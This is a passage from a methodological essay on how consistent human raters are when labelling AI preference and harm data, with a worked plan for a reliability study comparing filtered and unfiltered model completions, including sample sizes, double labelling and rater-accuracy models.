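Judging by the published counts, most of the PRISM pairs are probably two answers to the same message. In a robustness check, Ghafouri and colleagues list 43,933 similar pairs, about 29 per person, of which 54.9% conflict. People held only five or six conversations each, so they could hardly have typed near-identical prompts that often. The opening turns alone, with an average of 3.75 answers each, would supply about 42,000 pairs of answers to the same message.

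The conflict rate also stays between 54% and 55% whether the similarity threshold is 0.60 or 1.00, which Ghafouri and colleagues treat as a sign of robustness. But if people were giving similar items different scores, closer matches should produce fewer conflicts.

Their main table lists a much smaller pool, in which 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) conflict. The median of 56.4% fits the larger pool far better. Even in the smaller pool, only 65 of the 136 conflicts involved the same response.

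Ghafouri and colleagues' best reply is a stricter test that keeps only the conflicts in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. This left 44 conflicts, with an average gap of 35 points. When the prompt was "Hello", one person gave the response "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", where the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, and 14 as "constructed preferences", which people put together on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

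These cases are real contradictions, but they don't show how common contradiction is. To measure that, we would need to know how many identical pairs received consistent scores, and the researchers selected only conflicts. In some of the 44 cases, the person may also have given both scores at about the same time. A person is unlikely to have typed "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled" in two separate conversations. The model probably gave the same answer twice in one turn, and the person scored the two copies 91 and 50 side by side. That would suggest carelessness more than a change of opinion.

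### Seven pairs of prompts

All 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three pairs equivalent and decided which prompt was more harmful in the other four. In one of those four, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps about pupils. The average scores were 28 and 51, a sensible gap.

By the researchers' own appendix, raters put the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 cases, and the appendix counts these as consistent. The headline figure counts the same cases as conflicts, and they make up 44% of its 240. (The main text defines "consistent" differently, but only the appendix's definition fits the average scores.)

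The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test:

| Difference between a rater's two scores | Share of 281 observations |
|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 70.8% |
| 16 to 30 points | 12.5% |
| More than 30 points | 16.7% |

Sliders are imprecise, so some of this inconsistency is harmless. If a rater's scores varied around a fixed opinion with a standard deviation of 10 points, two scores for equivalent prompts would differ by more than 15 points 29% of the time, which matches the observed share. But they would differ by more than 30 points only about 3% of the time, and the observed share is 17%, so ordinary imprecision can't explain how often such large differences occur.

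Wording may explain some of the contradictions. In one pair of prompts, the user asks for dangerous ways to run a nuclear reactor, and one rater scored the two versions 100 and 0. The version that mentions "ignoring alarms" averaged 15 points more than the other, so many raters evidently found it worse. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a framing effect, though the prompts arguably weren't equivalent. On a pair about finding security flaws in an app, the averages were almost the same, 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. Those differences largely cancelled out across raters, which looks more like individual instability than a shared reaction to wording. This pair is the best evidence in PluriHarms for the paper's thesis, but it comes from 90 people and two prompts.

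### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The filter doesn't use the conflicts described above. It groups prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measures how much each rater's scores vary within a theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

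A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

This ratio is a doubtful measure of self-contradiction because PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts of different severity. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a question about prevention to a request for methods. One rater distinguishes between them, scoring them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another gives all five 90. If their other scores are similar, the second rater will have the lower ratio and count as more consistent.

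To test the filter, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They compared panels drawn from all raters with panels drawn only from the half with lower ratios. The appendix reports that the label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts, which is 11.3%, not the published 18.6%. The label changed for another 11 when the panels came only from the half with higher ratios. Together that makes 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published percentage may combine the two counts.

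The 13-point shift in average ratings that the paper also attributes to filtering is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

Raters with lower ratios scored prompts as more harmful (correlation −0.65), so the filter mostly selects stricter raters. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases labels towards leniency. It is at least as likely that strict raters score everything in a harmful theme near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for variance. Because so many prompts are borderline, some majorities would also change between any two panels of five. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many. The researchers acknowledge that it is not yet known whether the filter improves a reward model.

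### Showing raters the same item twice

Studies that repeat the same item avoid the dispute over similarity. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who were asked again after three days made the same choice between completions 68% of the time. Two studies led by Gavin Abercrombie measured both how consistent each rater was on repeated items and how much raters agreed with each other on the same items.

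In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), 22 people who had passed every attention check labelled 96 texts as hateful or not, then labelled them again two to eight weeks later. On average they gave the same answer 74.5% of the time, and the least consistent person did so only 20% of the time. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) had 16 people repeat four tasks after two weeks. It used texts on which earlier raters had disagreed, so its consistency figures are probably lower than a random sample would give.

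| Task | Two raters disagree | A rater contradicts herself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (2023 study) | 35.8% | 25.5% | 10.3 points |
| Offensive language | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1 points |
| Positive, negative or objective tone | 36.4% | 30.8% | 5.6 points |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 41.4% | 27.4% | 14.0 points |
| Whether a word refers to something | 23.8% | 19.5% | 4.3 points |

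The biggest difference is on a question about logic rather than one about offence or feeling. People may have had firm but different ideas of what "follows from" means.

Raters are more consistent with themselves on some other tasks. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person labelled the topics of news articles twice, without seeing her earlier labels the second time, and the two sets had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people who judged how similar two model responses were had high self-consistency, even when they saw the pair again in reverse order. But alpha between raters was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form.

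### Separating noise from lasting differences

Comparing self-agreement with agreement between raters shows how much of their disagreement is noise. Let p be the probability that one rater chooses A on a given comparison and q the probability that another does. If every answer is independent of the others, then for that comparison:

average self-agreement − agreement between the two raters = (p − q)²

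The gap is zero if both raters have the same probability of choosing A, and it grows as the difference between those probabilities increases. The overall gap is the average over many comparisons.

If raters repeat their own answers 80% of the time and agree with each other 70% of the time, two raters will disagree on 30 of 100 comparisons, and each will contradict herself on 20 when asked again. Noise therefore accounts for 20 of the 30 disagreements, and lasting differences between the raters account for the other 10. These figures would arise, for example, if each rater gave her favoured answer 89% of the time and the two favoured opposite completions on one comparison in six.

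If both figures are 70%, the gap is zero and noise within raters could explain all the disagreement. That noise may come from carelessness or from close pairs, so repeating a comparison doesn't show whether Anthropic's 63% reflects rater error or coin flips between similar responses.

By the same reasoning, noise accounts for about 70% of the disagreement over hate speech and 85% of the disagreement over tone, so a split vote does not always reflect a difference in values.

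The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Raters don't remember their first answers. If true self-agreement is 70% but people recall and repeat a third of their answers, measured self-agreement rises to 80%, and the extra ten points look like lasting differences.
- Their views and skill don't change in between. Real changes of mind lower self-agreement and can hide lasting differences.
- The conditions match. If the second showing reverses the order of the completions, a habit of choosing the first one lowers self-agreement, but it raises agreement between raters who saw the same order.
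- Raters' errors are independent. A shared passing influence, such as a news story that week, would raise agreement between raters and make the gap too small.

Memory is the hardest of these to control. Most of the studies that *Consistency is Key* reviews repeated items in the same session. Two earlier studies found that self-agreement fell as the interval between repeats grew, in one case over a month. In the hate-speech study, self-agreement did not fall further between two and eight weeks, though there were few data points.

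Raters can also contradict themselves without seeing any pair twice. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking for cycles, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This avoids the problem of raters remembering their earlier answer to a repeated pair, but random answers to the three comparisons form a cycle only a quarter of the time, so the test needs many triples. A rater may also produce a cycle by judging one pair on grammar and another on fluency.

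Two raters can disagree consistently without holding different values. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative and the other supportive, and both would pass every repeat test. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues hoped to diagnose individual items by combining raters' agreement with themselves and their agreement with each other. High self-agreement and low agreement between raters would suggest that an item is subjective. Their experiment didn't validate this method. Two experts who sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward barely agreed with each other, and their categories didn't match the measured agreement. It is safer to compare the two kinds of agreement as averages over many items.

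### What a single check cannot detect

When staff compare each label with their own opinion only once, as in Redwood's spot check, they can't tell a settled answer from one the rater would reverse next week. A blind check would put an upper bound on how often a contractor contradicts herself, just as it does on how often two contractors disagree. Within that bound, staff still couldn't tell her inconsistency from a lasting difference of opinion. Double labelling has the same weakness because it records only one answer from each person.

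*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) presents a model in which asking raters to label some items twice detects poor work better than comparing their labels with experts' labels, over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage is greatest when opinion on the items is nearly evenly split, because an expert's choice then reveals little about whether a rater was paying attention. One assumption of the model is that committed raters seldom contradict themselves, but the attentive raters in the hate-speech study did so on a quarter of the texts.

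Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to spot someone who answers at random on everything, but not to rank the other raters. A rater who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats has a measured self-agreement of 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 58% to 92%. Pooling the repeats across a workforce gives a much more precise estimate of its overall self-agreement.

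Majority labels are steadier than a typical rater's answers. In the hate-speech study, the majority label stayed the same on 88.4% of texts, compared with 74.5% for individual answers.

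## How to design a reliability study for completion comparisons

Suppose a team must show that a safety filter does not lower the quality of a model's stories. Like Redwood, it will have raters compare filtered with unfiltered completions and count a tie as half a win. The team needs a win rate near 50%, but careless answers would also produce that result, so it also needs evidence that the raters were careful. One study can measure the win rate and provide this evidence if the team plans the double labels, repeats and hard cases before collecting its final data.

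### How many comparisons to buy

The number depends on the smallest loss of quality the team wants to rule out. Lee gives a formula for the number of decisive answers needed to detect a win rate that differs from 50% by δ:

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / 4δ² ≈ 2.63 / δ²

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. Halving the difference quadruples the cost:

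| True win rate | Decisive answers needed |
|---|---|
| 60% or 40% | 263 |
| 55% or 45% | 1,051 |
| 52% or 48% | about 6,600 |
| 51% or 49% | about 26,300 |

Small differences are common. Of 34 pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each, six were within 10 points of an even split, and a typical pair among those six would need about 500 votes. Lee also proves that when a preference is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, no way of choosing prompts does much better than sampling them in proportion to how often they occur. A fixed set of curated prompts reduced the variation between prompts by about a third in his data, but a team that claims its filter works in ordinary use has to test it on ordinary prompts.

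Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive answers, which is too few. In his worked example, 50 answers give a win rate of 56%, from which he calculates a sample size of 731. The 95% interval around that 56% runs from 42% to 69%, so the real difference could be zero or three times the estimate. A pilot is a good way to find faults in the form, but the team should set δ by deciding how much quality it is willing to lose.

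As Lee stresses, failing to detect a difference does not show that two models are equal. A team that measures a 45% win rate on 100 answers has not detected a difference, but its filter could still be harmful. The team should fix a floor in advance, such as Redwood's 48%, and require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above it. By Lee's formula, if the true win rate is exactly 50%, the team needs about 6,600 answers for a 90% chance of passing this test. If 20% of comparisons are ties, 5,300 are enough, because ties count as half-wins and vary less than wins and losses. If the filter actually lowers the win rate by one point, the true rate is half as far from the floor and the team needs four times as many comparisons.

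Careless raters make this test too easy to pass, because random answers pull the measured win rate toward 50%. Double labelling lets a team estimate the largest effect this could have. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of decisive answers, about the rate among OpenAI's raters. In the worst case, every disagreement comes from random answers, which match half the time. Both raters were then careful on 46% of comparisons, since 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. Each was careful on √0.46, or 68%, so at most 32% of answers were random. A true win rate of 48% would then appear as 48.6%, so a cautious team would use 48.6% as its floor. Keeping the same chance of passing would take 2.2 times as many answers (1/0.46). The real noise is probably lower, because careful raters also disagree about close pairs.

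### Drawing a random sample and a hard one

The team gives each of 5,300 comparisons to one of 20 raters. To measure reliability, it draws 400 of them at random and gives each to a second rater. It draws this sample before discarding any disputed comparisons, because discarding them raises agreement. The sample comes from the data used to calculate the published win rate. Redwood's audit of an earlier round did not cover that data.

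A sample can miss part of the final data even in a careful project. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) describes a method for generating pairs of AI-agent transcripts in which one is meant to be better. Six people checked the intended answers for 150 pairs, all generated on the first attempt. But 230 of the 1,000 pairs in the final dataset came from later attempts, after automated judges had rejected the first. Chang and colleagues report checks of how representative the sample was, but people's answers on first attempts can't directly measure the accuracy of labels on retried pairs.

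A random sample contains few hard cases, so the team double-labels another 200 comparisons that it expects to be difficult. It chooses them by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking prompts for which the filter rejected most completions. Choosing comparisons on which raters had already disagreed would guarantee low agreement.

A good model for this design is a safety test of AI agents that operate phones, which Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* At each risky moment, such as a screen asking for payment, an agent can act safely, act unsafely, or do nothing useful. Two experts independently sorted a sample of the agents' actions into these three groups, and the researchers reported ordinary and borderline cases separately:

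| Sample | Actions | Raw agreement | Kappa | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 158 | 86.1% | 0.781 | 0.685 to 0.866 |
| Borderline | 40 | 85.0% | 0.748 | 0.570 to 0.910 |

Surprisingly, the experts agreed almost as often on the borderline cases. But with only 40 cases, the 95% Wilson interval for raw agreement runs from 71% to 93%, so borderline cases could still be considerably harder. Using the filter team's 200 hard comparisons would narrow the margin of error to about 7 points.

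The study should report results for the two samples separately. If raters agreed on 73% of the random comparisons and 60% of the hard ones, the pooled figure would be 69%, which describes neither the final data nor the hard cases. The random sample already contains hard cases in their natural proportion, so it gives the main result on its own.

### Keeping the answers independent

Tang and colleagues hid from each expert the agent's name, the reference label, the automated score and the other expert's answer. They calculated agreement before a third expert settled the disputes. They don't count an earlier review of their test cases, in which reviewers could see the initial label, as independent verification.

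The filter team should hide the first rater's answer from the second rater, along with which completion the filter produced. It should also mix the repeated comparisons into the raters' ordinary work, so that raters don't take extra care over the ones used to measure reliability.

The software should randomize which completion appears on the left, separately for each rater. Suppose two raters can't see a difference between the completions in a pair, and each picks the left one 70% of the time out of habit. They will agree on 58% of such pairs if both see the same order, and on 42% if they see opposite orders. With random order, they will agree on 50% on average. The team should save the order with each answer so it can identify raters who favor one side, because a rater who chooses the left completion 70% of the time overall is probably not reading closely.

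Each rater also answers 20 of her own comparisons a second time, with at least 20 others in between and the sides shuffled again. These repeats help separate noise from lasting differences between raters. The second labels and repeats add 1,000 answers to the original 5,300, an increase of 19%.

The team needs to set rules for removing bad raters before it sees any win rates, or it may be tempted to remove those who dislike the filter. In Schmidt and colleagues' study of search results, a separate group handled recruitment and quality control. It could exclude annotators only for reasons unrelated to the result, such as failing attention checks or agreeing poorly with others. It excluded one person, and restoring that person's work changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

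### The margin of error on agreement

If raters agree on 73% of comparisons, the simple formula for a proportion gives these margins:

| Double-labelled comparisons | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±12 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 200 | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

Chang and colleagues' check fits this pattern. The generated answer matched the majority answer from three people on 73.3% of 150 pairs, with a 95% interval from 66% to 80%.

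If chance agreement is one half, correcting for chance doubles the margin of error. Agreement of 73% then corresponds to a coefficient of 0.46, plus or minus 0.17 with 100 comparisons and 0.09 with 400. With 100 comparisons, the interval overlaps three of Landis and Koch's bands, from "fair" to "substantial".

Most coefficients have no simple formula for the interval when many raters share the work, so researchers usually use the bootstrap. It imitates drawing new samples by reusing the one at hand:

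1. Draw 400 comparisons at random from the 400, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all. Both answers to a comparison stay together.
2. Calculate the coefficient on this new set.
3. Repeat the first two steps 2,000 times and sort the results.
4. Discard the lowest 50 and the highest 50. The remaining values span the 95% interval.

If several comparisons share a prompt, the team should draw whole prompts rather than individual comparisons, because answers about the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Tang and colleagues, who had sampled the actions of eight agents, drew whole test cases for this reason. Schmidt and colleagues drew whole search queries.

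This procedure shows how much agreement would vary with other comparisons, but not with other raters. If the same two people label all 400 comparisons, the interval could be narrow even if both people judge unusually. Rotating the second labels among all 20 raters reduces this risk. The team can also leave out each rater in turn and recalculate agreement. When Schmidt and colleagues did this with their 46 annotators, alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581, so no single annotator had much influence on it.

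### Why several weak raters can give a reliable average

Single raters in that study were not very reliable, with an alpha of 0.571 (interval 0.535 to 0.604). The average of about three grades had a reliability of 0.802. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published the formula connecting these figures, both in 1910.

Suppose each rater's score is the sum of a value that all raters share and an error of her own. Across items, the shared values have variance T and the errors have variance E. Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from the shared values:

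r = T / (T + E)

Averaging k raters leaves the shared value unchanged. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out and their variance falls to E/k. The reliability of the average is therefore:

R = T / (T + E/k)

Dividing the top and bottom by T + E replaces T with r and E with 1 − r. Multiplying both by k then gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For three raters and r = 0.571, R is 1.713 / 2.142 = 0.80, which is very close to the published value. The small difference may exist because some documents received more than three grades.

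The formula also gives the number of raters a project needs. If single-rater reliability is 0.46, which corresponds to 73% agreement, a project would need five raters per comparison to reach a reliability of 0.8. If it is 0.26, which corresponds to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, the project would need twelve. These figures apply to the share of raters who prefer A, which contains more information than a majority vote.

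James distinguishes the reliability of a single rating from that of an average, and a project should report whichever matches the labels it uses. A reward model trained on single ratings learns from labels with a reliability of 0.46, regardless of how reliable the average of five raters would have been.

The filter team wants an average over many prompts, so it doesn't need a panel of raters for every comparison. If it can collect 5,000 answers, it could ask one rater about each of 5,000 comparisons or five raters about each of 1,000. If single-rater reliability is 0.46 and ties are ignored, the margin of error on the win rate is about ±1.4 points with one rater per comparison and ±2.3 points with five. Panels are worth the money when individual labels matter, as they do for gold items or a small test set.

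Averaging removes only the errors that raters make independently. If all the raters overrate calm prose, that preference becomes part of T, and the formula counts it as reliability. Even a tiny shared influence limits what more answers can achieve. Lee calculates that if the correlation between all answers were 0.0001, detecting a 5-point difference would take 1,174 answers instead of 1,051. At a correlation of 0.001, no number of answers would be enough. He treats this as a worst case, and found almost no such correlation among Chatbot Arena votes on the same prompt. That test would not detect a taste that raters share across all prompts.

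### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Averaging treats all raters alike, though some are better than others. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each rater's errors without gold items, using doctors' assessments of patients as their example. *BayesJudge* follows the same idea by using a separate table for each rater.

The model assumes that every comparison has one correct answer and that each rater has fixed error rates, such as how often she answers B when A is correct. The calculation starts by treating the majority answer as correct and estimates each rater's error rates by comparing her answers with the majority's. It then re-estimates the correct answers, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

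A small example shows why this is possible. Three raters judge the same large set of comparisons under forced choice. A and B are correct equally often, and each rater is equally accurate on both. Let a₁ be the first rater's accuracy and s₁ = 2a₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If the raters' errors are independent, then for any two of them:

2 × agreement − 1 = s₁ × s₂

Suppose these are the agreement rates:

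| Raters | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two values gives s₁² × s₂ × s₃, and dividing by the third leaves s₁². So s₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, s₁ is 0.8, and the first rater is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for the second rater and 70% for the third. (The figures would fit equally well if all three were wrong that often, so the method has to assume that raters usually do better than chance.)

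Accounting for these accuracies can change a verdict. If the first rater answers A and the other two answer B, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.96. A majority vote would give B, but under the model A and B are almost equally likely.

### How the independence assumption fails

Now suppose the second and third raters stop reading and copy their answers from the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time. They agree with each other on every comparison and with the first rater on 66%. The calculation then estimates the copiers' accuracy at 100% and the first rater's at 66%, although she is still right 90% of the time.

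Partial copying has a similar effect. Suppose the second and third raters are each right 80% of the time working alone, but each asks the chatbot about a random half of the comparisons. Their true accuracy falls to 75%. They agree with each other on 73% of comparisons, whereas independent raters of that accuracy would agree on 62.5%. The model estimates their accuracy at 84% and the first rater's at 79%, so the best rater again ranks last.

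The assumption can also fail with honest raters, because some comparisons are harder for everyone. If three raters are each right on 95% of the easy half and 55% of the hard half, their true overall accuracy is 75%, but the model estimates 82%. If two careful people want different things from a story, there may be no single correct answer to estimate.

The team could not detect the mistake from these three agreement rates, because in examples like these some set of three accuracies always fits them. A fourth rater gives six agreement rates but only four accuracies, so the team may notice the mistake when no set of accuracies fits. If all four raters consult the same chatbot, however, the fit may still be perfect. Gold items are the better safeguard because their answers come from outside the group of raters.

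### Raters who consult chatbots

Researchers have measured chatbot use mainly in tasks where people write text. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models for writing tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites that estimate and a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used language models for open-ended questions.

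Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed it. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

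None of these figures measures how often raters ask a chatbot which completion is better. Clicking on A or B takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so raters may feel less need for help. But chatbot use would also be harder to notice, because a click has no writing style. An AI-like style was one of the two most common clues in the survey, along with unusually fast work.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. Language models also scored significantly higher when the researchers used the assisted labels as the answer key.

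The experiment shows that help from one source can shift many people's answers in the same direction, and the usual quality checks would not have caught the shift. Assisted raters were no faster than the others, perhaps because they had an extra question to answer. They failed comprehension checks at about the same rate, and most assisted groups reported more confidence in their answers. Because the suggestions were part of the task, the experiment can't show how often raters seek such help on their own.

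In the filter study, a chatbot that tends to choose gentle stories would raise both the filter's win rate and the raters' agreement, and both figures would be weak evidence of what readers think of the stories.

*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes several precautions against raters using AI. The researchers told participants not to use AI, blocked known browser agents, and flagged anyone who selected and copied text. They also put three attention checks in each batch of 30 posts and excluded the work of anyone who failed two. They acknowledge that no protocol can rule out AI use. A rater can photograph the screen without copying anything, and a chatbot can easily follow an attention check that states which answer to choose.

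The team could also ask popular chatbots to judge the same comparisons and look for raters who match one of them unusually often. A high match isn't proof, because an AI judge can agree with a rater more often than another person does. In Schmidt and colleagues' data, the AI judge agreed with a single annotator on whether a document was useful 78.4% of the time, while a second annotator did so 74.2% of the time. Gold items that the chatbots get wrong would provide stronger evidence, because a rater who repeats their mistakes on many of those items is probably using one. Some raters could also repeat part of the work under supervision. If they agree much less often there, the original answers may not have been independent.

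### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of answers, because readers can calculate almost everything else from it. Here is an invented result for the 400 random comparisons:

| First answer | Second: filtered better | Second: equally good | Second: equally bad | Second: unfiltered better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered better | 126 | 12 | 3 | 18 | 159 |
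| Equally good | 11 | 22 | 3 | 13 | 49 |
| Equally bad | 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 19 |
| Unfiltered better | 19 | 14 | 4 | 136 | 173 |
| Total | 159 | 52 | 18 | 171 | 400 |

The report should then give these figures:

- Raw agreement, which is 292 of 400, or 73%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 77%.
- One coefficient, named and chosen in advance, with its interval. Krippendorff's alpha suits a rotating group of raters and is 0.58 here, with an interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.64.
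- The tie rate, which is 17% of all answers.
- Reversals, of which there are 37. That is 9% of all comparisons, and 12% of the 299 on which both raters were decisive.
- Comparisons that one rater called "equally good" and the other "equally bad", of which there are seven.

The reversals matter most for the claim about the filter. By the same worst-case reasoning as before, if the raters worked independently, 37 reversals in 299 mean that at most about 13% of decisive answers were random. A true win rate of 48% would then appear as about 48.3%, so an interval entirely above 48.3% would still support the claim. Allowing for the margin of error on the reversals would raise that threshold slightly.

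The team should then report the same table and figures for the 200 hard comparisons, along with the rule it used to select them. James also recommends describing how the project assigned raters to items and handled missing answers. For the filter study, that means stating how many people took part, what they could see, and whose work the team removed and why.

The report should list each rater's number of answers, tie rate, share of left-hand choices, agreement with other raters, and self-agreement on repeated comparisons, and it can do so anonymously. Each of the 20 raters gives about 265 answers in the main study, enough to show an unusual tie rate or a habit of choosing the left side. But each rater gives only about 40 answers in the random double-labelled sample, so the estimate of their agreement with others has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.
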